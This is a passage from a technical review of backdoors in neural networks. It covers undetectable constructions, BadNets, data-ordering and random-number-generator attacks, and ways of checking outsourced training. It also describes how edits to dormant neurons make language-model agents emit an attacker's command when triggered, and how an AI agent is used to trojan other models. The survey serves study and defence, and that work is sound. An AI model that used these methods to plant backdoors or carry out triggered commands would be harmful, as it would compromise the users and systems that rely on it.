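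A bank that tried to fine-tune such a network would see no improvement and would probably investigate, which makes the attack less practical. The proof also covers only losses computed from the network's outputs. It does not cover weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, or pruning, in which the user deletes units that stay inactive on clean data. The unit that activates on a valid signature is inactive on all clean data, so pruning could well remove it.

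These proofs apply to the signature construction and to networks rebuilt in triplicate. They do not show whether the white-box attacks below survive training, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Obfuscated networks

A supplier can hide the signature check from someone who has the file by scrambling the whole model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) does this with indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. The formal guarantee is only that, given two programs of the same size that behave identically on every input, no efficient test can determine which one was obfuscated.

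Obfuscation is not enough by itself, because its guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, and a backdoored classifier and an honest one do not. Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that this guarantee was too weak for the purpose if applied naively. One-way functions help to solve the problem by letting an attacker write two versions of a lock that look alike, one that some key opens and one that no key opens. A classifier with the lock that no key opens behaves exactly like the honest classifier, so after obfuscation no efficient test can tell those two apart. No efficient test can tell the two locks apart either, so the honest classifier and the one with a working lock are also indistinguishable.

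To apply this to networks, Kalavasis and colleagues convert a trained network into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever training method produced the original. They extend the attack to language models. Text has no low-order bits to adjust, so the attacker hides the key in the wording with steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking content. This version assumes that a suitable steganographic method is available.

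Nobody has built either version, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for real networks. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether weaker or heuristic obfuscation would be enough.

### A sparse signal under added noise

Choudhary and colleagues set out to plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in the kinds of image classifier people use in practice. Their attack starts from a clean pretrained network. The main part of the network, the encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the last few layers turn those numbers into a category. The attack changes only the last few layers.

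The attacker first picks a secret direction *s* with few non-zero entries in the encoder's output. It then searches for a faint pattern that shifts the encoder's output along *s* when added to any picture, changing no pixel value by more than 24 out of 255. This pattern is the trigger. In each of the later layers, the attacker selects some units and alters the list of weights *w* that feeds each one:

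*w̃* = *w* + η + ξ*s*

Here ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the unit responds to the secret direction, and η is Gaussian noise added to all the weights in the list. Units with large positive ξ pass the signal on and define the secret direction for the next layer. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target category.

The noise η makes a proof possible but contributes nothing to the attack. Choudhary and colleagues define a clean reference model with weights *w* + η, which has the noise but no signal. Even a tester who knows the original weights *w* and subtracts them is left with either pure Gaussian noise, if the model is clean, or Gaussian noise with slightly more variance along an unknown sparse direction, if it has been altered. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem that also underlies the 2022 ReLU construction. If that problem is as hard as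 researchers believe, every efficient test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider.

The researchers tried the attack on three kinds of network and three sets of pictures: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). ViT-Small is a vision transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the attacker's chosen category. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs:

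| Pictures and network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN, ViT-Small | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
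| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB, ViT-Small | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The success rate on traffic signs varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the accuracy loss as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

They also ran three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger and flag the model if they find a suspiciously effective one. They scored each detector by the gap between the share of backdoored models and the share of noise-only models it flagged. The gap averaged 0.12, where 1 is perfect. Each comparison used only ten models of each kind, and the researchers ignored the sign of the gap, so guessing would also score above zero. A detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would average about 0.16.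 By that standard, Neural Cleanse, at 0.14, did no better than chance. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings, but ten models are too few to tell whether that was luck or a real weakness.

Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test, and it does better on some of these models. The noise-only version of ResNet-18 on house numbers scored 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the backdoored version scored 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. A tester who rejected everything below 93% would catch most of the backdoored models and reject hardly any of the noise-only ones. The test is efficient, and the defender has access to the data under the paper's own threat model. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about ever wider layers, but it does mean that the guarantee did not yet hold for that network. The test fails on ViT-Small with CIFAR-10, where the backdoor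 lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. It also requires some idea of how accurate the clean model should be, which someone downloading an unfamiliar checkpoint may not have.

### Directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise. Their attacker trains a classifier with one extra layer before the output, then records that layer's activity for pictures of a source class and a target class. The attacker uses a simple linear classifier to find the direction that best separates the two classes, and keeps only the direction's largest entries. The attacker then multiplies the extra layer's weights by a matrix that increases their variance along this direction, and merges the extra layer into the output layer. The delivered network therefore has the standard architecture and differs from the clean version only in the output layer's weights.

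The attack works for one source class at a time, with a trigger that the attacker computes from at most 500 images. Across 16 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, the average success rate on backdoored networks ranged from 85% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most nine points, and Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor for any of the pairs.

However, the same triggers often fooled the clean networks too, succeeding more than half the time in nine of the 16 pairs. In one pair of tissue types, the success rate was 96% before the attacker altered the weights and 100% afterwards. That trigger was essentially an adversarial example, and the backdoor added almost nothing. At the other extreme, a trigger for misclassifying one type of blood cell as another never worked on the clean vision transformer but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one.

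Eggen and colleagues say they have no proof that their attack is undetectable. The 2022 proof for ReLU networks requires a random secret direction and Gaussian weights, and this attack has neither. Its direction comes from the model itself, so a capable tester could estimate it. The researchers conjecture that detection is still impractical, because training naturally leaves many directions with unusually high variance and a tester could not tell which one an attacker had amplified. They don't know how strong the amplification can be before detection becomes practical. The conjecture applies only to clients who have no clean model for comparison and cannot train one.

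### Undetectable compared with what?

Every claim of undetectability is relative to some clean model, and the four constructions use different ones:

| Construction | Clean model for comparison | Support for undetectability | What a user of ordinary checkpoints could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any honestly trained classifier | Proof, for tests that only query the model | A circuit with no role in classification |
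| Kalavasis and colleagues | A trained classifier that its maker then obfuscated | Proof, for tests with full access | A scrambled circuit instead of the expected layers |
| Choudhary and colleagues | A pretrained classifier with added Gaussian noise | Proof, for tests with full access and ever wider layers | Unexplained noise; lower accuracy |
| Eggen and colleagues | An ordinary trained classifier | Conjecture | Lower accuracy in some cases; otherwise unknown |

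None of the white-box proofs compares the backdoored model with an ordinary trained network, which is what most users expect to receive. The only white-box attack whose model is compared with an ordinary one has no proof.

Kalavasis and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that a company may want to obfuscate its models to protect its methods and private training data. If honest companies did this routinely, an obfuscated model would not arouse suspicion. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this scheme are contrived, since they too must contain obfuscated circuits. The objection is persuasive for now, because a bank that had ordered a ResNet-18 would immediately see that it had received something else, and a company that wants to protect a model can keep the weights and sell access to it.

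The dispute over added noise is more evenly balanced. Eggen and colleagues call the reference model of Choudhary and colleagues a strong assumption because its weights do not come from any natural training process. They also point out that the proof that the signal gets through relies on ReLU units, which many modern networks do not use.

Choudhary and colleagues anticipate the first objection by counting a model as clean if it behaves cleanly, wherever its weights came from. The noisy version classified 97% to almost 100% of test pictures the same way as the original, so a sound detector has to pass the noisy version too. No efficient test can separate the noisy version from the backdoored one, so any detector that catches the backdoor must also reject harmless models.

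This is a good argument against a universal detector, but a user may not need one. A bank loses little by rejecting a harmless model if honest suppliers rarely send models like it. Suppose the attacker started from a public checkpoint. The bank could compare the two files and find that the encoder is identical but some weights near the output have changed. It could not prove that the change was a backdoor, but it could discard the file and use the original. A model hub could not reject models as freely, because people often upload compressed, merged and fine-tuned models, and a rule against unexplained changes would block many of them.

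If the supplier trained the model itself and never published a clean version, the bank has nothing to compare the weights with and would have to recognise the noise from the weights alone. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their detector results carry over from the noisy reference to the original model because the two behave alike. That reasoning works for tests of behaviour, but the theorem doesn't rule out a test that reads the weights and separates noisy models from ordinary ones even when their answers agree. Whether such a test would work probably depends on how much noise the attacker needs and how regular honestly trained weights are, and there is no theory of that regularity.

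### Remedies that need no detection

A client can try to make a backdoor harmless without finding out whether there is one. A client that specified the training procedure could demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed it, which would expose any change to the weights after training. Goldwasser and colleagues note that to block the random-number attacks as well, the client would have to supply the random numbers, have the supplier prove that they were drawn correctly, or get them from several servers of which at least one is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof is also little help to a bank that hired the supplier for its expertise and has no procedure of its own to check against.

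The bank can instead change how it uses the model. In randomised smoothing, it makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them all and averages the answers. If Snoogle hid a trigger in the last digits of the loan amount, noise of a few hundred dollars would scramble it while barely affecting decisions on applications without the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. Let *g*(*x*) be the average of *h*(*x* + *t*) over Gaussian noise *t* with standard deviation σ in each input (σ no longer stands for a signature). Then for any two inputs

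|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where 3.84 is a rounded value of *e*√2. Two nearby inputs share most of their noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. The bound requires no assumption about *h*, which matters because a malicious supplier may have built it. Enough copies give a good estimate of the average: about 1,060 keep the error below 0.1 with 99% confidence, regardless of the size of the network.

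Smoothing can make the model less accurate. If the correct answer changes by at most *L* when the input moves by one unit, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2*L*σ√*d* to the average error for an input with *d* components. Real applications will not meet these conditions exactly, but the bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own data. The protection against small triggers holds whether or not these conditions are met.

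The bank does have to know how large the trigger might be. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the trigger used by Choudhary and colleagues can have a length of up to 5.2 in a 32-by-32 colour picture. Guaranteeing that such a trigger moves the output by no more than 0.5 would require a σ of about 40. Even the sharpest version of the bound requires a σ of about 8, which is eight times the difference between black and white, and that much noise leaves nothing of the picture. Less noise might stop the trigger in practice, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

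An attacker who knows σ can also plan for it. One wrong bit invalidates a signature, so noise easily breaks the basic signature backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code would let it tolerate noise much smaller than the trigger. Mild smoothing does not disable the Fourier backdoor, because its key reverses the decision on almost any input, including the noisy copies. In the Python experiment by Collins and colleagues, random noise less than a tenth as long as the key would scramble the network's features, so smoothing would ruin that classifier well before it disabled the key.

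*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) drops the smoothness assumptions and examines when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. It finds that defence is possible in principle but can be computationally hard. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on removing backdoors without finding them, and cite *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) as a theoretical starting point.

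## Experiments on training run by someone else

Gu and colleagues studied outsourced training in 2017, five years before the first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable. Their backdoors are not guaranteed to stay hidden, but they work in ordinary networks that adjust every weight during training. The proofs about random numbers do not cover such networks. Later researchers gave the attacker less control, in some cases only over the order of the data or the output of a random number generator. Others have looked for ways to check what a provider did during training.

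### BadNets

In the full-outsourcing case, the client chooses an architecture and a training set, and the provider returns the weights. The client accepts them if their accuracy on held-out data reaches a target, which might come from a service agreement or a simpler model the client trained itself. The provider can do anything during training, but the weights have to fit the agreed architecture, so the provider cannot attach a separate trigger detector. The network itself has to learn to recognise the trigger alongside its normal task.

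Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed their labels, and trained the network on the original and altered images together. For handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough of a trigger. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. The network failed to give the attacker's chosen label to at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

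They then trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American road signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. All figures are percentages:

| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb as trigger | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
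| Picture of a flower as trigger | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The average accuracies would probably pass the client's test. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. A client who checked each class separately might notice this, but only with a network without the backdoor for comparison. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled their photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

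In the transfer-learning case, the client downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs by keeping the early layers, which detect shapes, and retraining the last three layers from scratch on clean data. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A network adapted from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a much weaker form, and it caused general errors instead of the single misclassification the attacker had chosen.

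The attacker can strengthen the backdoor before uploading the network. Gu and colleagues found groups of units that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. Accuracy on Swedish traffic signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honestly trained network. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

A provider can also weaken the signs that detectors such as Neural Cleanse rely on. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that used a learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) a hundred times smaller for triggered images than for clean ones. Neural Cleanse then missed half of the backdoored models.

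### Clean data in a chosen order

Training processes the examples in small batches. For each batch, software computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. This method, called stochastic gradient descent, relies on random batches, whose gradients on average match the gradient for the whole dataset.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, examined what happens if an attacker chooses the batches. Suppose training starts from weights θ₁ and processes *N* batches with learning rate η. Let *g*ⱼ be the gradient of batch *j* at the starting weights and *H*ⱼ the matrix of its second derivatives. The final weights are approximately

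θ₁ − η Σⱼ *g*ⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ

Of the two sums, only the double sum depends on the order of the batches, because earlier batches have changed the weights by the time batch *j* is processed.

The simplest use of this is sabotage. The attacker needs no access to the client's model. It trains a small model of its own on the data as they pass, ranks the examples by that model's loss and delivers them in ranked order, for instance easiest first. On CIFAR-10, a network that normally reached 90.5% accuracy peaked at 26% to 31%, and that peak came during the first pass through the data, before the attacker had begun reordering. Changing only the order of the batches did less damage, leaving accuracy at 78% to 80%. In a variant with freshly sampled data on every pass, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points.

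A client would reject a model that performed this badly, so a backdoor is the greater danger. To plant one, Shumailov and colleagues used a method known as gradient matching. A training step uses only the combined gradient of a batch, so two different batches with similar gradients have similar effects. The attacker first prepares a poisoned batch *P*, with triggers and false labels, but never feeds it to the model. It looks instead for a batch *X* of clean, correctly labelled images that minimises

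‖∇*L*(*P*) − ∇*L*(*X*)‖

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss at the current weights. In the experiments, the attacker sampled 300 clean batches at random and used the closest match, with some ordinary examples mixed in so that normal learning continued.

The table gives the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that the network put in the attacker's chosen category. There are ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

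| Attack | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Poisoned images and labels | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Clean data, flag-like trigger, attacker sees the model | 91.0 | 77.1 | 69.5 |
| Clean data, flag-like trigger, attacker does not | 56.3 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
| Clean data, white lines, attacker sees the model | 33.9 | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Clean data, white lines, attacker does not | 17.6 | 16.6 | 16.2 |

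The 91% success rate shows that a backdoor can be planted without poisoned data, but the attack is fragile. Results for the flag varied by 13 to 23 points (one standard deviation) depending on the target category, and the white lines barely worked unless the attacker could see the model. Both triggers alter about 30% of the image, so they are not subtle. The last attack batches also came at the end of training, so it is unclear how long the backdoor would survive further training.

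"Data ordering" is also a slightly misleading name for the backdoor version, because the attacker uses some clean examples repeatedly and may leave others out. Some of the sabotage attacks, by contrast, use every example exactly once. A client with a reliable log of which examples were in each batch could notice the repetition.

A provider with full control has little reason to use this attack, because poisoning the data works better. The attack matters more when the attacker controls only part of the pipeline. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the software that samples the data as possible places for the code. An organisation that trains on its own machines with its own clean data still depends on all of these.

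Nobody appears to have published a clean-data backdoor of this kind in a large language model. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested sabotage by putting a short, adversarially chosen selection of examples at the start of training. All four orderings reduced accuracy only modestly, and the model kept learning.

The closest evidence from language models comes from the fine-tuning experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), where attacks worked best when the poisoned data was spread evenly through training. When all of it came at the start, later training on clean data reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. If clean-data attacks fade in the same way, an attacker would have to intervene near the end of training or keep repeating the attack.

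### Weakened random number generators

Randomised smoothing averages a model's answers over noisy copies of each input, so a bank that uses it depends on the source of the noise. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with that source without changing the model or its training.

Smoothing can give each input a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input should alter the answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer and *p*₂ the share that get the runner-up, the radius is

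*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, shares of 80% and 20% give a radius of 0.21. Now suppose the noise pushes inputs in only some directions and misses the ones in which the answer changes. The shares might become 99% and 1%, and the radius would rise to 0.58 although the model was no safer.

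Dahiya and colleagues changed the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy. The generator produces 64-bit random numbers, and the library turns each into a Gaussian number. One bit determines whether the result is positive or negative, and the crudest version of the attack always sets it to positive. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, this inflated the certified radius by up to 81 times, and by more than half for 28% of the images.

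Statistical tests easily detect this attack in a long sequence of bits, but not in a short one. The simplest of the 15 tests in NIST's suite counts ones and zeros. The attack turns a one into a zero about once in every 128 bits, which removes about 7,800 ones from a million bits, while the count normally varies by only about 500. In a 100-bit sequence, the shortest that NIST recommends for this test, the attack changes less than one bit on average, while the count normally varies by about 5.

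Subtler versions tamper with fewer of the numbers. One still inflated the radius by up to 18 times and another by up to 6 times, but the radius grew by more than half for only 9% and 7% of the images, respectively. The three most sensitive NIST tests reliably rejected these generators only when the sequences were longer than 100,000 bits.

The NIST suite also tests the raw bits, whereas smoothing depends on the distribution of the Gaussian numbers made from them. Dahiya and colleagues therefore ran the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard test of whether data are Gaussian, on 5,000 numbers. It clearly detected the 18-fold attack but missed the 6-fold one. They recommend tests for the distributions that machine learning uses, with samples of around 100,000 numbers for Gaussian noise. Constant testing during use is impractical because the NIST suite already takes hours to run.

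The attacker needs access to the generator. This is a strong assumption, but it has a precedent. Dahiya and colleagues point to Dual EC, a generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard and that the company RSA made the default in its encryption library. In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed an NSA programme to plant weaknesses in encryption standards.

The experiments used one small image classifier, and there seems to have been no later test on a large model. They also deal with checking a model rather than training it. Better statistical tests would not stop the training attacks in the proofs, because the doctored numbers in those attacks are meant to pass every efficient test.

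### Checking the provider's work

A client that demands proof of honest training also has to secure the random numbers used in it. Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies, with different requirements. In one, the client supplies the numbers and needs a sound generator of its own. In another, the provider draws the numbers and proves that it did so correctly. That proof has to cover how the provider produced them, because doctored numbers can look random to a client that inspects them.

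Several servers can draw the numbers jointly by using a coin-flipping protocol of the kind Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. Each server picks a number and publishes it in a sealed form that it cannot change later. When all the sealed numbers are in, the servers open them and add them up. If at least one server picked at random, the total is random, because the others committed to their numbers without knowing that server's number.

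If the same random numbers also determine the order of the data, a provider that follows the procedure cannot choose its batches. Shumailov and colleagues likewise want developers to be able to show where the randomness used to select their batches came from.

These remedies protect clients who rent computing power but not clients who hire expertise, a case Goldwasser and colleagues leave for future work.

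### Repeating steps at several providers

Jia and colleagues have competing providers repeat one another's work instead of using cryptography. The client picks the architecture, data, settings and starting weights. A main provider trains the model in stretches of, say, 2,000 steps and returns the weights after each one. For some randomly chosen stretches, the client sends the same starting point to several other providers and compares the models they return.

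Honest providers return slightly different models because they process the data in different orders and their hardware rounds numbers differently. A provider that also trains in a backdoor should return a model that differs more. The client measures the distance between models by hiding parts of some reference images and recording how each model's outputs change. It then finds the tightest cluster among these distances, which should come from the honest providers, and tests statistically whether the main provider belongs with them.

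The main experiment had 16 simulated providers, eight of them honest and eight planting different backdoors. Over 15 runs with varying settings, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. The abstract describes this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but the method identified all 120 of those and misclassified one honest provider as malicious.

The defense also withstood attackers who knew how it worked. They trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one on the reference images but could not match it closely enough to pass. A simpler measure, the distance between the models' weights, was easier to evade because the attacker only had to lower the learning rate.

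If a client uses *n* providers and repeats a share *c* of the training steps, the extra work is *c* × (*n* − 1) full training runs, plus the comparisons. In the worst case, where the attacker needs only one step to plant the backdoor, the chance of catching it is also *c*. The statistical test needs about six honest providers, so if half of all providers are dishonest, the client needs twelve. A 10% chance of catching a one-step attack then requires 1.1 extra training runs, and repeating every step requires 11.

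This estimate is probably too pessimistic for BadNets-style attacks, because networks tend to forget a backdoor that the attacker does not reinforce. It is fair for a supplier that edits the weights directly, which takes a single change. A client worried about direct edits should always repeat the last stretch of training.

The method also assumes that the dishonest providers do not collude. If they return identical backdoored models and there are at least as many of them as honest providers, the client may mistake their cluster for the honest one. In a test with only three providers, two of them honest, the researchers had each provider do the same job five times. This exposed the dishonest one, but results from six independent honest providers are stronger evidence than repeated results from two.

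Two kinds of backdoor from the proofs could still pass the client's check. The client measures distance only by querying the models, so a black-box undetectable backdoor would pass by definition. If a compromised library on the client's machine had planted a backdoor in the starting weights, every provider would start with it, and even the honest ones would return models with whatever part of it survived training.

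All the experiments used image classifiers, except for one test with BERT, a language model fine-tuned to sort news stories. The distance measure does not work for models that generate text, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable replacement.

### Exact replay, spot checks and proofs

Providers are harder to compare because even honest ones do not always return identical weights. The weights differ because computers round after every addition, and different chips add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. These differences accumulate over thousands of training steps and can hide tampering.

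Software that fixes the order of every operation removes this problem. *Verde* (2025) uses it to settle disputes between providers that have run the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the step at which they diverged, then the single operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. Only one provider needs to be honest, because any provider that cheated will lose the dispute. Fixing the order slowed training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%.

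In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a complete training run at the company Gensyn. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on about 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 80,957 steps. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint of the model after every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card and should get exactly the same bits. Replaying the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so they plan to have many volunteers check different steps.

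The replay covers the random numbers and the data order, both of which follow from a published seed. If a provider swapped in poisoned images or chose clean batches by gradient matching, the resulting step would fail the check, but only if volunteers replayed it.

On 48 processors, training was 5.2 times slower than with optimised standard software, or about 6.7 times slower with the fingerprints that the real run computed at every step. Without that slowdown, a four-week run would have taken about four days. The slowdown is far greater than the 60% in *Verde*, probably because the comparison was with faster software. To reduce the computation needed, Donaghy and colleagues also used low-precision arithmetic and a tenth of the training data of a comparable open model, and their model does worse on standard tests.

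Spot checks take much less computation. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have a program on the trainer's machine record a fingerprint of the weights and data at each step and replay a random 1% of the steps. For models of up to 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. If a trainer cheats in 300 steps, the chance that at least one of them is replayed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it cheats in only one step, the chance is 1%. The method therefore protects well against poisoned data spread through a run, but poorly against one direct edit to the weights.

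The low overhead also depends on the strong assumption that obfuscation alone can stop the suspect from altering the checking program, which runs on a computer the suspect controls. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption and use a stronger cryptographic method in their security proof. Trusted hardware such as a secure enclave, a part of a processor that runs code the machine's owner cannot change, could replace the obfuscation. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an enclave recomputes a random selection of the steps that an ordinary graphics processor performs, so cheating in only a few steps would again have a good chance of going unnoticed.

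Cryptographic proofs of training can cover every step without trusted hardware or honest competitors, but they remain slow. Liu and Sharma cite the zkDL system, which takes up to a second per step for a network of 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving a run like Gensyn's could take around 150 days, before allowing for larger batches. *OVIG* (2026) says such proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models. It proposes instead checking that gradients match within a tolerance, which allows for ordinary rounding differences but could also let an attacker make small changes undetected.

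| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What the client relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated stretches (Jia and colleagues) | Image classifiers and BERT | *c* × (*n* − 1) training runs | About six honest providers that do not collude |
| Settling disputes (*Verde*) | 1 billion parameters | About 60% more time | One honest provider |
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | 5.2 times the training time, or 6.7 with fingerprints | Enough people replaying steps |
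| Replay of 1% of steps (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | A program that the trainer cannot alter |
| Proof of every step (zkDL) | 10 million in the cited figure | Up to a second per step | Cryptographic assumptions |

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a language model reaches a claimed score on public text, without revealing the model's weights. The proof covers only the score, so a backdoored model that scored well enough would also qualify.

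Even a perfect record of training shows only that the provider followed its stated recipe. A provider hired for its expertise writes that recipe and may also choose the data. It could include poisoned examples in the declared dataset, train on them exactly as stated and pass every check that reruns the training. Publishing the data lets other experts look for the poisoned examples, but they might have to find a few hundred among millions of documents.

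## Experiments on planting and finding backdoors in downloaded checkpoints

A user who downloads a checkpoint rarely gets a training record that anyone could replay. The uploader may have trained the model honestly, or may have taken someone else's clean model and changed a few weights. In November 2026, two research groups showed that this kind of tampering takes little work. Whether the user notices depends on which tests they run and whether the attacker prepared for them.

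### Hidden responses in unused neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Lazarus, an attack developed at Microsoft. It targets agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out the commands they write. The attacker wants the agent to write one particular command when a trigger appears in the user's request or in something the agent reads during the task, such as a program's output. Even a short command can do great harm, because it can download a longer program and run it with the agent's access to files and passwords.

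A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers *h*, which successive layers update. In the kind of layer that Lazarus alters, each neuron adds the following to the running result:

silu(⟨*g*, *h*⟩) × ⟨*u*, *h*⟩ × *d*

Here *g*, *u* and *d* are the neuron's weights, and *d* is a fixed direction that makes some tokens more likely to come next. The gate is silu(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If ⟨*g*, *h*⟩ is 10, it outputs almost exactly 10, but if ⟨*g*, *h*⟩ is −10, it outputs about −0.0005 and the neuron has practically no effect.

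A neuron whose gate stays shut on ordinary text can therefore be set to strongly promote a token without affecting normal use. Lazarus assigns one neuron in the last such layer to each token of the command. Each gate opens only when the trigger is present and the model has already written the earlier tokens, so the neurons fire one after another.

The attacker also needs neurons that the model can work without. Zeng and colleagues call neurons dormant if switching them off barely changes the model's predictions. In two of their three models, they could switch off 128 neurons while the average KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, stayed below 0.001. At a divergence of 0.001, on average at most √(0.001/2), or about 2.2%, of the probability moves from some tokens to others.

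They also prove that editing *P* neurons is enough for a command of *P* tokens, with very little further change to ordinary predictions. The main condition is that a flat boundary separates the values of *h* for triggered text from those for ordinary text. In the experiments, simple linear classifiers often found such a boundary, more easily for triggers that appeared during the task than for those in the user's request.

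Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons in its last layer, and the attack changed seven of them. The table shows results for triggers that appear during the task:

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
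| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The attack also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT. The command never appeared without its trigger. For Nemotron, the researchers checked 2,169 recorded sessions without the trigger, so the command probably appears in fewer than 0.14% of similar sessions.

The figure of 23 examples slightly understates the attack's difficulty, because it counts only the data used to fit the weights. The researchers used larger datasets to choose the neurons and settings. They measured success on recorded sessions, by checking whether the model predicted each token of the command when given the tokens before it. How often a triggered agent would carry out the attack in a complete live task is still unknown.

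Different agent software requires commands in different formats, which makes the attack less reliable. A single edit of Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 75% of cases with one kind of software, 26% with a second and 40% with a third. The fitting data covered only the first two.

Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the edit. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. Each task was attempted only once, so a gap of four could easily be chance. Single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

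### AI agents that edit other models

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to do the editing. The targets were five vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Three of them screen images for unsafe content, and the attacker wanted them to pass unsafe images as safe. The other two read text in documents, and the attacker wanted them to give a fixed false answer.

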